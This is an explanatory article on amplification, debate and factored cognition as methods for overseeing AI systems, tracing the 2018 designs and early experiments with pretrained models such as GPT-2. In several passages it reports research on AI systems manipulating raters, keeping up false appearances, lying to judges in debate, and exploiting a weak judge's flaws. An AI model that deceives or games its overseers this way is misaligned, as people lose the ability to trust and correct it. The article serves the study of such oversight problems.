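# Pretrained language models as the building blocks of amplification and debate

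## The basic ideas of amplification, debate and pretraining

Amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to check directly. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI system answer them, and combines the results into an answer that the system then learns from. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner. Both proposals assumed a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. In 2019, researchers began to build the same schemes from language models that had already learned from large amounts of text.

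### The oversight problem

Training a system requires a signal that measures how well it is doing. For the board game Go, a program can count the score. Most useful tasks have no such program, so people supply the signal, and how they do it depends on what they can do themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) distinguish three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, for the system to imitate. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but they can judge the results, and the system can learn from their ratings. For the hardest tasks, people can do neither, because the behaviour may be impossible to follow without help or the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice.

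Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe such tasks as "beyond human scale" and give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Suppose a city must choose between a metro line and a network of fast buses. Its engineers could train a system to imitate human planners, but the planners' judgments may be far from optimal. They could train it to predict how transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years to collect. Or they could reward something easy to measure, such as riders' reported satisfaction, and hope that it tracks the long-term good of the city. Christiano and his co-authors warn particularly against this last option, because a system that optimizes reported satisfaction hard enough may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings.

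This problem is generally called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. They also want the supervision to stay effective as models pass human level, which rules out any method that works only because supervisors can still spot mistakes unaided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer should be able to steer the stronger system with far fewer resources than that system uses.

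### Amplification, distillation and HCH

In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of many calls to a model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a planner, H, who cannot say which transit plan is better but can name questions that would help. H first asks which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. Each question goes to a separate copy of an AI system, X. The question about cost is split into construction, maintenance and the disruption of building, and construction is split into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. H reads the answers and decides. Amplify(H, X) denotes the person and the copies together.

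Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk the city should accept and how to weigh a cheaper plan against a more reliable one. There is no outside score for these judgments, and amplification is designed to work without one. The goal is defined only by how H splits questions and recombines answers, and X is supposed to learn H's values along with the skill.

Calling on a person and a crowd of copies for every answer is slow. The remedy is distillation: engineers train X to give, directly and alone, the answers that the slower combination produced. Iterated amplification, also known as IDA (iterated distillation and amplification), repeats the two steps:

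X(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, X(n)))

If the new X can do alone what the old X could do only with help, a planner with copies of the new X can take on harder questions than before. The copies don't need to work together efficiently, because even if ten of them do only 10% better than one, the next version can learn from that improvement.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions behind the scheme. A person must be able to identify the smaller components of any piece of a task, and must be able to do the smallest pieces. Its example is defending a computer network, which splits into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Such interactions make splitting hard. In the transit case, the copy that estimates ridership and the copy that estimates cost both need to know how many trains will run per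 hour, and if they guess differently, their answers will be inconsistent.

Christiano had already named the ideal form of this process in 2016. He called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Imagine a person with access to a question-answering machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. The person is then consulting a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, and so on. The planner asks a copy which plan is cheaper, and that copy asks another what tunnels have cost in similar cities. Each place in the tree where someone answers one question is a node.

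HCH is a precise definition of what a person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of themselves. It involves no learning, and nobody could run it. Christiano thought it was the best precise account of a person's considered judgment available at the time, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. Iterated amplification is a practical attempt to approximate HCH. Christiano and colleagues hope that the trained agent, X, will approximate the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H. Training uses the splits into subquestions to produce answers and then discards the splits, so X may reach the same answers without reasoning through the tree.

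### Factored cognition

All of this depends on whether thinking can be divided into smaller tasks. Factored cognition means thinking by way of many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone who does not see the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page of the research non-profit Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that their answers appear immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. If each copy had 100 copies of its own, and each of those had another 100, the bottom layer alone would hold a million people with 15 minutes each, or more than 28 years of uninterrupted thought.

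It is less clear how much of that time would be useful. A stranger could answer "What did recent metro tunnels of this length cost per kilometre?" without being told about the city, but probably could not answer "Would people in the northern suburbs take to the buses?" unless the question included a good deal of local knowledge. Ought leaves open which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach.

Christiano and colleagues are optimistic, though they leave a convincing demonstration on real tasks to later work. They note that human organisations often do much better than individuals, and that copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no office politics or conflicting interests, and can work one after another when a task does not divide into parallel jobs. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the staff of a planning department also share years of context,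 which workers in factored cognition lack by design.

### Debate

In the debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

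Suppose Alice recommends the metro and Bob recommends buses, which he says cost a third as much. The judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bob's figure leaves out the cost of a bus depot, and Bob answers by naming a suitable site that the city already owns. The debate continues until one of them makes a statement that the judge can assess and the other cannot answer. Irving and colleagues give an example with the same structure about choosing a holiday. Bali is ahead of Alaska until one debater points out a passport problem, and is ahead again when the other replies that an express passport takes only two weeks.

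All the points and counterpoints about the two plans form a tree far too large for the judge to read, and the debate follows only one path down it. That path is informative because the players are strong and opposed, so if Alice's case had contained a weaker point, Bob would have attacked that one instead. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell whether an expert's move was good, but can count the score after two experts have played the game out.

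Whether debate works then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting, and they list reasons for doubt. Judges may cling to what they already believe. Many decisions also depend on weighing a lot of evidence, whereas a debate follows one line of it. The transit question looks like such a decision, since the metro might be better on a dozen small counts and decisively better on none. To handle these decisions, they propose letting one debater state the overall balance and the other attack any part of it. This works cleanly when the considerations can simply be added together, but they do not know whether it works in general.

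More recent work has added to the doubts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that true statements can mislead through their framing, so a judge may confirm the right claim and still adopt an interpretation that the debater chose for strategic reasons. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found in its experiments that debate helped human judges, but when weaker language models were the judges, its effects ranged from clear improvement to a loss of accuracy.

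In theory, amplification and debate should be about equally powerful. Irving and colleagues compare both to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. One can define this class through games of polynomial length, which resemble debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, which resembles amplification. They offer this only as an analogy. In practice, the designs differ in who answers the subquestions. Under amplification, an independent copy of X answers each one, with no stake in the final verdict. Under debate, the answers come from a debater defending a position. That gives debate an advantage when the relevant subquestions are hard to find, because the opponent has a reason to look for one that weakens that position.

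### Pretrained language models

Debate was always meant to take place in ordinary language, but no suitable system existed until pretraining made one possible. In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that open-ended dialogue models were still far from human performance, and they ran their one machine experiment on images of digits.

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, engineers train the model on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from selected web pages,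 books and Wikipedia.

Predicting text well can require many other skills. If a document contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, for example, predicting the next line well requires knowing how to multiply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses this example and adds that continuing a story or a forum argument well requires some model of what the participants believe and want.

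Such a model can be applied to a task by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting steers the model through the text it receives, without changing its weights. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a written instruction, one worked example, or several examples (typically 10 to 100), followed by a new case to complete. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with the instruction alone and 71.2% with a prompt full of examples, while a model trained specifically for such questions scored 60.5%. On another test, Natural Questions, the specially trained model did better, scoring 36.6% against 29.9% for GPT-3 at its best. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen dataset or reward. Brown and colleagues say it usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

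With a pretrained model, the city's planners wouldn't need to train a model specifically to break questions into subquestions. They could write out a few hard questions, each followed by a sensible list of subquestions, then add "Which of these two transit plans is better?" and let the model continue the pattern.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained and not trained further. It continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Given only a question about transit costs, it may well produce a second question, because questions often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on human comparisons of different outputs to produce InstructGPT, which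 has the same architecture and differs only in that extra training. Models like this, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant, are called assistant models.

The line between a base model and an assistant is not sharp. A base model becomes a rudimentary assistant if its prompt looks like a conversation between a user and an assistant; Marks and colleagues mention one such prompt with fourteen sample conversations. On their account, later training refines a character that the base model could already play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some support. It identifies the internal direction that corresponds to the assistant character in two fine-tuned models. Pushing the matching base models along this direction tended to make them write in the voice of helpful human types.

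Still, the extra training can affect a model's predictions of what a person would say. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which the user is about to report a coin flip that decides which task comes next. The base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the coin as fair, while the assistant version put substantially more probability on whichever side led to the harmless task. This result comes from a single model, but it shows an assistant's preferences affecting its predictions about someone else.

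### The parts of the two designs

Taken apart, amplification and debate need much the same components, though they fill them differently.

| Part | Amplification in 2018 | Debate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | X, which at first answers at random | Two debaters, also random at first, which can share one set of weights |
| Way to split the task | The person, or a model trained to imitate the person's splits | The debaters, by choosing which point to contest |
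| Source of subanswers | Independent copies of X | The debaters |
| Training step | X learns to predict the combined answers | The debaters play each other for the judge's verdict |
| Critic or opponent | None in the basic version | The other debater |
| Judge | The person, who weighs the subanswers | The person, or a model trained to predict the person's verdict |

By 2022 a programmer could fill most of these roles with one model and a few prompts. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial from that year, teaches readers to amplify models like GPT-3 through recursive question-answering and debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, later used large language models as the debaters and in place of the human judge. The exception is the training step, and Bowman and colleagues note that prompting only approximates debate because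 the full method requires training the two sides against each other. What changed when one pretrained model could fill every role, and how much of the original case for amplification and debate still holds?

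## How the 2018 designs were to be trained from random weights

In 2018 neither amplification nor debate could start with a system that already understood English well enough to discuss transit plans. An agent with random weights had to become competent through a person's help or by competing in a game. The two proposals rely on different mechanisms for this, and their experiments tested only some parts of the designs.

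### Amplification with a random agent

Christiano and colleagues train two models side by side. X answers questions, and H′ imitates a person, H, by learning which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers. X needs more examples than H could produce, so H gives a modest number of demonstrations and H′ then takes over. H′ should need far less data than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

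Four processes run at the same time:

1. The system draws a question from a chosen pool, and H answers it with help from X. H asks a subquestion, X replies, H asks another, and after a fixed number of these H gives a final answer. The system stores the whole transcript.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict each subquestion and each final answer that H produced.
3. The system draws many more questions, and H′ answers them with help from X. This time the system keeps only the question and the final answer.
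4. X trains to produce those final answers directly from the questions.

The processes run at the same time because each one changes the conditions for the others. As X improves, its replies change, and H′ has to learn how H would react to replies H has never received before.

One of the experimental tasks shows the loop clearly. A permutation, σ, is a shuffle: it sends every number in a list to some number in the same list, and no two numbers go to the same place. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 to 8. Applying it five times to 1 gives 8, which mathematicians write as σ⁵(1) = 8. H splits such questions by halving the power:

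σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

With k = 2, the rule for odd powers becomes σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x))). To find σ⁵(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 7, asks X for σ²(7) and gets 5, and then looks up σ(5), which is 8, without using X. Christiano and colleagues call single steps like this lookup primitive questions, and the environment always answers them correctly. H can learn about the particular shuffle only through these questions.

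That is how the exchange goes once X is competent. At the start X "behaves randomly", so its replies about σ² are noise and the answer H builds from them is usually wrong. But H can work out σ²(1) and σ³(1) from lookups alone. X learns squares and cubes from those answers, and H can then use X for these to reach the fourth to seventh powers. X learns these in turn, and the range keeps doubling up to the 63rd power, the highest in the experiment. Computing σ⁶³(x) by lookups alone takes 63 lookups, but once X knows the 31st power, H needs two questions and one lookup.

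Errors accumulate from one level to the next. If X gets 99% of squares right, an answer about σ⁵ that depends on two squares will be right about 98% of the time, and X will be slightly less accurate than that when it learns to imitate those answers. Christiano and colleagues observed that accuracy at each level trailed accuracy at the level below. The gap stayed small in their experiments because the lowest level quickly became almost perfect and the others followed.

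### Five toy tasks

They tried the method on five problems of this kind, each with a rule for splitting that fits in a line or two.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of a shuffle of 64 numbers? | Apply the half-power twice, with one extra step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y, find z, look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
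| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x, in a forest of 64 vertices? | Find a vertex on the way to the label, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is y from x in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What does a function add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

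A short hand-written program, not a person, filled the role of H in all five tasks. OpenAI said that a real person would have introduced complications and that it planned to use one later.

X performed nearly as well as a network trained by ordinary supervised learning on questions paired with their correct answers. It needed modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But the supervised network required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification made between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. X still trained on a very large number of examples, but X and H′ generated them. The result shows that a small amount of an expert's time can be enough if the expert's way of splitting questions is easy to learn.

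The shortest-path task also shows how a random agent can improve without being given the answer. To find the first point on a route, the program takes one suggestion from X and a second candidate, either from X again or chosen at random from the starting point's neighbours. It discards any candidate that isn't a neighbour. If both are neighbours, it asks X how far each is from the destination and returns the closer one. While X is still bad at the task, the random neighbours are the only sensible candidates. X's distance estimates become reliable for nearby points first, because the program can check without X whether two points are adjacent. Better estimates then help the program pick better routes.

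Christiano and colleagues acknowledge three simplifications in their experiments. They replaced the person with a program, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. All five tasks have correct answers that a computer can easily find, although the method is meant for tasks without such answers. Finally, X learned by imitating answers, but for many important uses they expected to derive a reward from the amplified system and train X to maximise it.

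The pool of questions was another simplification. X can help with a subquestion only if it has trained on questions like it, so the pool has to include the subquestions, their subquestions, and so on. For the toy tasks, Christiano and colleagues could choose a pool that already had this property, but a designer who began with questions about transit systems would have to construct one. They also started X on problems of size 8 and increased the size towards 64 whenever X predicted its training answers with at least 85% accuracy. This gradual increase was also help from the designers, though it was not specific to amplification, since the supervised network needed it too.

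The experiments used no natural language. X was a Transformer, the same general type as GPT-3, but its whole vocabulary in any task consisted of 10 to 30 symbols, and a "sentence" had between two and eight of them. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, because modelling H might require, for example, "a high-quality language model" to predict what the person does. They still expected splitting a problem to be easier to learn than solving it, since a person who can solve a problem without X can also solve it with X's help. This is reasonable, but the advantage may be smaller outside the toy tasks. Halving an exponent works for every question in the task, and nobody has a comparable rule for deciding between a metro and buses.

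By mid-2019, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller knew of no other implementation of the method and no published work applying it to natural language (*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, 2019). They point out that Christiano and colleagues trained a new model for each task, so nothing X learned about shortest paths could help it with permutations. The subquestions were also always smaller versions of the original question, whereas a transit planner's subquestions cover construction, finance and commuting habits.

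Evans and colleagues use long multiplication to show how the method could fail. A network that can already add large numbers, and so is not starting from random weights, could learn that 8 × 17 is 8 × 10 plus 8 × 7 and reduce any product to single digits in this way. But the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of a problem, and no network can in general compress an exponentially large tree of steps into one pass. A small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one pass even from correct answers, and learning from its own answers would usually be harder. As a reason for optimism, they cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which trains a network to imitate the results of a long search through possible moves. The network plays very well, though not perfectly. Unlike amplification, however, AlphaZero has an outside check, because the final result of each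 game corrects the network.

### A more capable starting agent

The program for iterated amplification sets X to random weights, then repeats amplification and distillation. Its safety is much easier to argue for from a different starting point. Suppose that H wants a personal assistant and that the first agent, X(0), has learned by imitation to do the job almost as well as H would. It understands requests in English, writes emails and arranges meetings. It has no abilities that H lacks, but it works much faster, and H can run many copies. H might have one copy schedule the team's meetings, another handle the lunch order and another work on the budget, then combine the results into better decisions than H could reach alone. Because every copy behaves as H would, there is some reason to expect the whole arrangement to pursue what H wants.

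No imitation method available in 2018 could have produced X(0), so the toy experiments started X from random weights. Trained this way, X gains its abilities gradually, within the pool of questions the designers supply. The safety argument about the assistant requires an agent that already acts as H would across the whole job, including in situations H never demonstrated, and includes no account of where such an agent comes from.

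Given a suitable X(0), three further properties have to hold:

1. Distillation preserves alignment. When engineers train a fast agent to behave like a slow overseer who wants the right things, the agent must not acquire other aims or lose track of something that the overseer values.
2. Amplification preserves alignment. H must be able to call on many copies of a well-meaning agent without the combination starting to pursue something that none of the copies would.
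3. At least some people can extend their abilities without limit by repeating the process. This supposes a threshold of general competence above which a person with equally able assistants, and as much time and memory as they need, could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve.

Even these may not be enough. The permutation results provide no evidence about the first two, because a network that composes permutations has nothing resembling an aim. The third is about people, so a hand-written program cannot provide evidence about it.

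The first property depends heavily on the method of distillation. Imitation is a cautious option that keeps the agent, X, close to behaviour people have already shown. It also keeps X near their level of ability, and amplification is supposed to take it further. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) considers training by reward instead. X proposes an answer to a question, the amplified system rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This can produce better answers than any demonstrator would have given, but it can also take X far from the demonstrators' behaviour. In the discussion below the post, Christiano wrote that reinforcement learning was the form of distillation he usually had in mind.

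In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that if the amplified system had any weakness as a judge, a long enough training run would eventually find an answer that exploited it, and training would then reinforce that answer. William_S agreed, and thought the imitation version had the same problem when the person being imitated searches through many possible answers. One hope, which had not been demonstrated, was that the judge could apply more computation to each new candidate, so that no deceptive answer got through.

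### Debate as a game that agents learn

In debate, each agent trains to make the judge more likely to pick its side, and neither is assigned a false answer to defend. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, honesty should prevail at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training methods would find such an equilibrium and stay near it. They also hope that the resulting agents would be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures.

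Their comparison with complexity theory shows why a weak judge might be enough. Replace the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If this judge answers question q alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If an agent may offer a supporting statement x for the judge to check, the judge can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent may reply with y, the answer is yes when

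there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts (q, x, y).

As far as anyone knows, each additional reply extends debate to a larger complexity class. When the number of replies can grow polynomially with the length of the question, that class is PSPACE.

For example, suppose the question is how many numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. The correct answer is six, but Alice says seven. She must also say how many fall in each half of the range, and she claims four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob contests the upper half. Alice divides her three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob contests 12 to 15, and after one more division he contests 14 to 15, where Alice has claimed one prime. She has to name it and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

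The judge only had to do a few small sums and test one number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would need 30 divisions instead of four. If Alice had said six, she could have given correct figures at every stage, and Bob would have had nothing to contest. But the example relies on debaters who can count the primes in any range, and the general theorem gives them unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake.

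Irving and colleagues propose training the debaters, Alice and Bob, through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. They describe it as a natural curriculum. When both agents start at random, Alice only needs to be better than a random opponent. As she improves, Bob has to improve too, so the difficulty rises with their ability and nobody has to arrange problems by difficulty. Self-play had already produced very strong programs for Go, chess and the video game Dota 2.

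The analogy with Go is weakest at the start of training. Go has a winner even when both sides play at random, so the first games contain some information about which moves are better. Two debaters that produce random letters would give a human judge little reason to prefer either one, and the judge's only feedback is a verdict on the whole debate. It could take a vast number of verdicts before either agent wrote a sentence. Irving and colleagues mention that developers could train debaters partly on statements written by people, though they present this as a way to bring debate closer to amplification.

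Irving and colleagues also worried about later stages of training. Two agents might learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One could then return to lying and win for a while. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles. DeepMind used such a pool for the first version of AlphaGo but not for later ones. They knew of no theory that explains why self-play should stabilize in general.

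### The test on images of digits

"AI safety via debate" tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image-recognition network that never saw a whole digit. It first learned to recognise digits from a few bright pixels picked at random, reaching 59.4% accuracy with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The judge was then left unchanged while two debaters, who both saw the full image, took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name in advance. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge rated more likely.

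The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar could choose whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best for each image. Part of the increase over random pixels comes from the judge having to compare only two digits in the debate, instead of choosing among all ten. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar named no digit in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess out of all ten was wrong. The honest side then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This version is also harder for the honest side because the liar can change its story during the game, but the judge still did better than with random pixels, by 15 and 11.5 percentage points.

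Both debaters used Monte Carlo tree search instead of a trained network. This method explores possible continuations of a game before every move. It ran 10,000 simulated continuations per move and scored the end of each by consulting the judge the debater was trying to persuade. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling the limit of what debaters could do. The experiment shows that strong play favoured honesty in this game, but it does not show whether two networks could learn to play that well from random weights.

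The judge could also be more certain of a pixel than of an argument in words, because a debater could reveal a misleading pixel but not a false one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned this game into a general mathematical model. The answer depends on a number of features of the world, the debaters take turns revealing features truthfully, and the judge updates correctly on each one but stops after a fixed number. If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on no more than N, optimal play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as possible.

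Kovařík and Carey's examples of failure resemble familiar problems in human argument. If the question is whether all twelve bridges on a route are sound, and they are, the honest debater has to show the judge every bridge, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. On other questions, the judge stays undecided until the last feature appears, or a dishonest debater can raise an unlikely difficulty that takes several turns to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest comparing the results when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If the order matters a lot, the debate probably tracks the truth poorly. In the digit game with six pixels, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first, a fairly small difference.

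These failures result partly from restricting the debaters to single features. In an ordinary conversation, the honest debater could ask which bridge is supposed to be unsound, and the opponent would have to name one. Kovařík and Carey think that such commitments, and the ability to make broad claims that an opponent can test, are probably critical to debate's success. Both require a fairly rich language, which the 2018 agents did not have.

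### People as debaters

Irving and colleagues had people play every part in a test that involved conversation, because no language model could yet do so. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal only one pixel during the debate. The players narrow their dispute until one pixel is enough to settle it. If Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob might reply that it is a blade of grass, and Alice can answer that grass would continue to the edge of the rectangle.

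The honest player usually won in informal debate games at OpenAI. But people find it hard to invent detailed lies quickly, so the experimenters generally limited how fast the judge could ask for information. Otherwise, a judge could tell both players to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds and identify the liar without evaluating any argument, which would not work on a machine that lies as fluently as it tells the truth. Because people may also prefer honesty for its own sake, the experimenters told one player to lie, whereas the design leaves both debaters free to choose.

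Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued for a programme of such experiments. Debate depends on people being good enough judges, which researchers could study without waiting for machines that can debate. They suspected that debate corrects the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the errors of judges below it, but they did not know which side people fall on. A useful test needs questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, a plausible false answer, and some facts that the judge can check. The debaters also need practice, because an honest debater who beats a clumsy liar may still lose to a skilled one.

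Trials with experts showed how much the format of a debate matters. In a debate about a question in theoretical computer science, the non-expert judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never realised it, and the judge sided with the dishonest debater. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. Other judges then read the transcript, but they could not pick up on hesitation or tone of voice.

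Human debaters already have language, general knowledge and years of experience in argument. Experiments with them can therefore show a lot about judges and formats, but nothing about how an agent with random weights would learn those abilities.

### The assumptions about training

The two designs relied on four things that the experiments had either supplied by hand or left for later:

1. Language ability would develop during training or come from human examples. An agent trained by amplification would pick it up from the answers that H composed, and a debater would pick it up from whatever persuaded the judge. Plans for a better start were already appearing. Irving and Askell suggested adding text from books or the internet to the data from human questions. Christiano wrote in the discussion under William_S's post that he expected "to use an autoregressive model as an initialization in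 any case", which means a model that produces its output piece by piece, as language models do.

2. Goals would come from people's decisions during training. In amplification these were H's choices about how to divide a question and weigh the answers, and in debate they were the judge's verdicts. Random weights contain no prior picture of what a good answer is, so there was nothing for these decisions to compete with. Irving and Askell wanted to preserve this separation when they proposed adding text. Ideally, they wrote, the text would serve only as information about the world "devoid of normative content", and human answers would distinguish good patterns from bad ones. Books and web pages are full of opinions about what is good, however, and a model that learns to predict them learns the opinions as well.

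3. The curriculum would come from the process itself. Amplification needed some questions that H could answer alone, and a chain of slightly harder ones in which each link prepared X for the next. Debate needed two opponents of similar strength and a judge who could tell a slightly better argument from a slightly worse one, even in the earliest games.

4. Safety would come from the structure of training. In amplification, every round had to pass on H's intentions intact, beginning with an agent too weak to do harm. In debate, an opponent would expose any attempt to mislead, so that honesty became the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the training process could be unsafe even if the equilibrium at the end of it was not. They also expected developers to need other methods for situations unlike those in training.

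## The first systems that started from a pretrained model

In July 2019, Evans and colleagues suggested a simplification in which a single model would learn to answer questions, split them into subquestions and combine the subanswers. One model could learn all three tasks because each turns one piece of text into another. At the time, nobody had published a test of iterated amplification in natural language. By the end of October, both Ought and OpenAI had reported experiments with GPT-2, the smaller predecessor of GPT-3.

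### Splitting questions with GPT-2

Ought tested a system on Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that need more than one fact. For example, to answer which role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*, you have to find out who the actress is and then which character she voiced. The system used GPT-2 to break each question into subquestions, sent each subquestion to Google, and combined the results into an answer. It got about 30% of the questions right. This was amplification with a search engine in place of X, so GPT-2 did not have to know the facts.

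Ought also tried estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, and collected its own examples of how people split them. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny species of frog, you can divide the volume of the frog by the volume of one cell. GPT-2 could learn from these examples only when they followed a rigid format, with a line for each quantity and a line for the formula. Even then, its steps matched the human ones just 15% of the time, though this measure is strict because a question can have several good splits. Ought called the two results weak initial evidence that fine-tuning a general language model to split questions might work. It had not yet studied cases where a good split depends on world knowledge the model gained in pretraining.

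Collecting human splits is slow, so Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a model without them in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*. They gathered more than 10 million simple questions, most of them from a web crawl, and matched each hard question with two simple ones on similar subjects. A pretrained model learned from these rough matches to turn hard questions into simple ones. A second model answered the simple questions, and a third used the results to answer the original. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs, their score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 77.0 to 80.1. It rose by 10 or 11 points on two versions of the test with different distracting paragraphs.

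The subquestions helped by finding the relevant sentences, which the final model could then work from. When Perez and colleagues gave the final model only the sentences that contained the subanswers, without the subquestions, it scored 80.2. With the subquestions alone it scored 76.9, no better than without splitting the question.

### Judges who could read 650 characters

Ought did not think the models of 2019 could reason about open-ended questions, so it tested most of its ideas on people. At first, participants split a task into pieces, did the pieces and assembled the result, which Ought called factored generation. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which experts answer the whole question and other participants split up the work of checking the answers. Ought switched partly because checking is often easier than answering, as with a Sudoku, and because factored generation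 had needed extremely large trees of subtasks for any interesting task. It also had the later training of models in mind, because a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly also needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts is better.

In experiments Ought described in October 2019, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and one answered honestly while the other gave a false but plausible answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge, with the same limit, had to decide whose reply was honest. The rounds formed a tree, and a branch ended when a judge chose between the experts without asking another question. The experts could lie about everything except quotations and where those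 appeared in the text. The design combined the tree of questions from amplification with the opposed experts from debate.

Ought could not show that this worked reliably. Participants mostly found tactics specific to this game, whereas Ought wanted ways of splitting questions that would carry over to others. The dishonest expert could also win because one judge made a simple misreading. The trees were still too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without producing an answer to the top-level question. Ought then let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, which is close to how a debate proceeds.

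For its next experiment, Ought (2020) had experts build the whole argument in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the claim failed.

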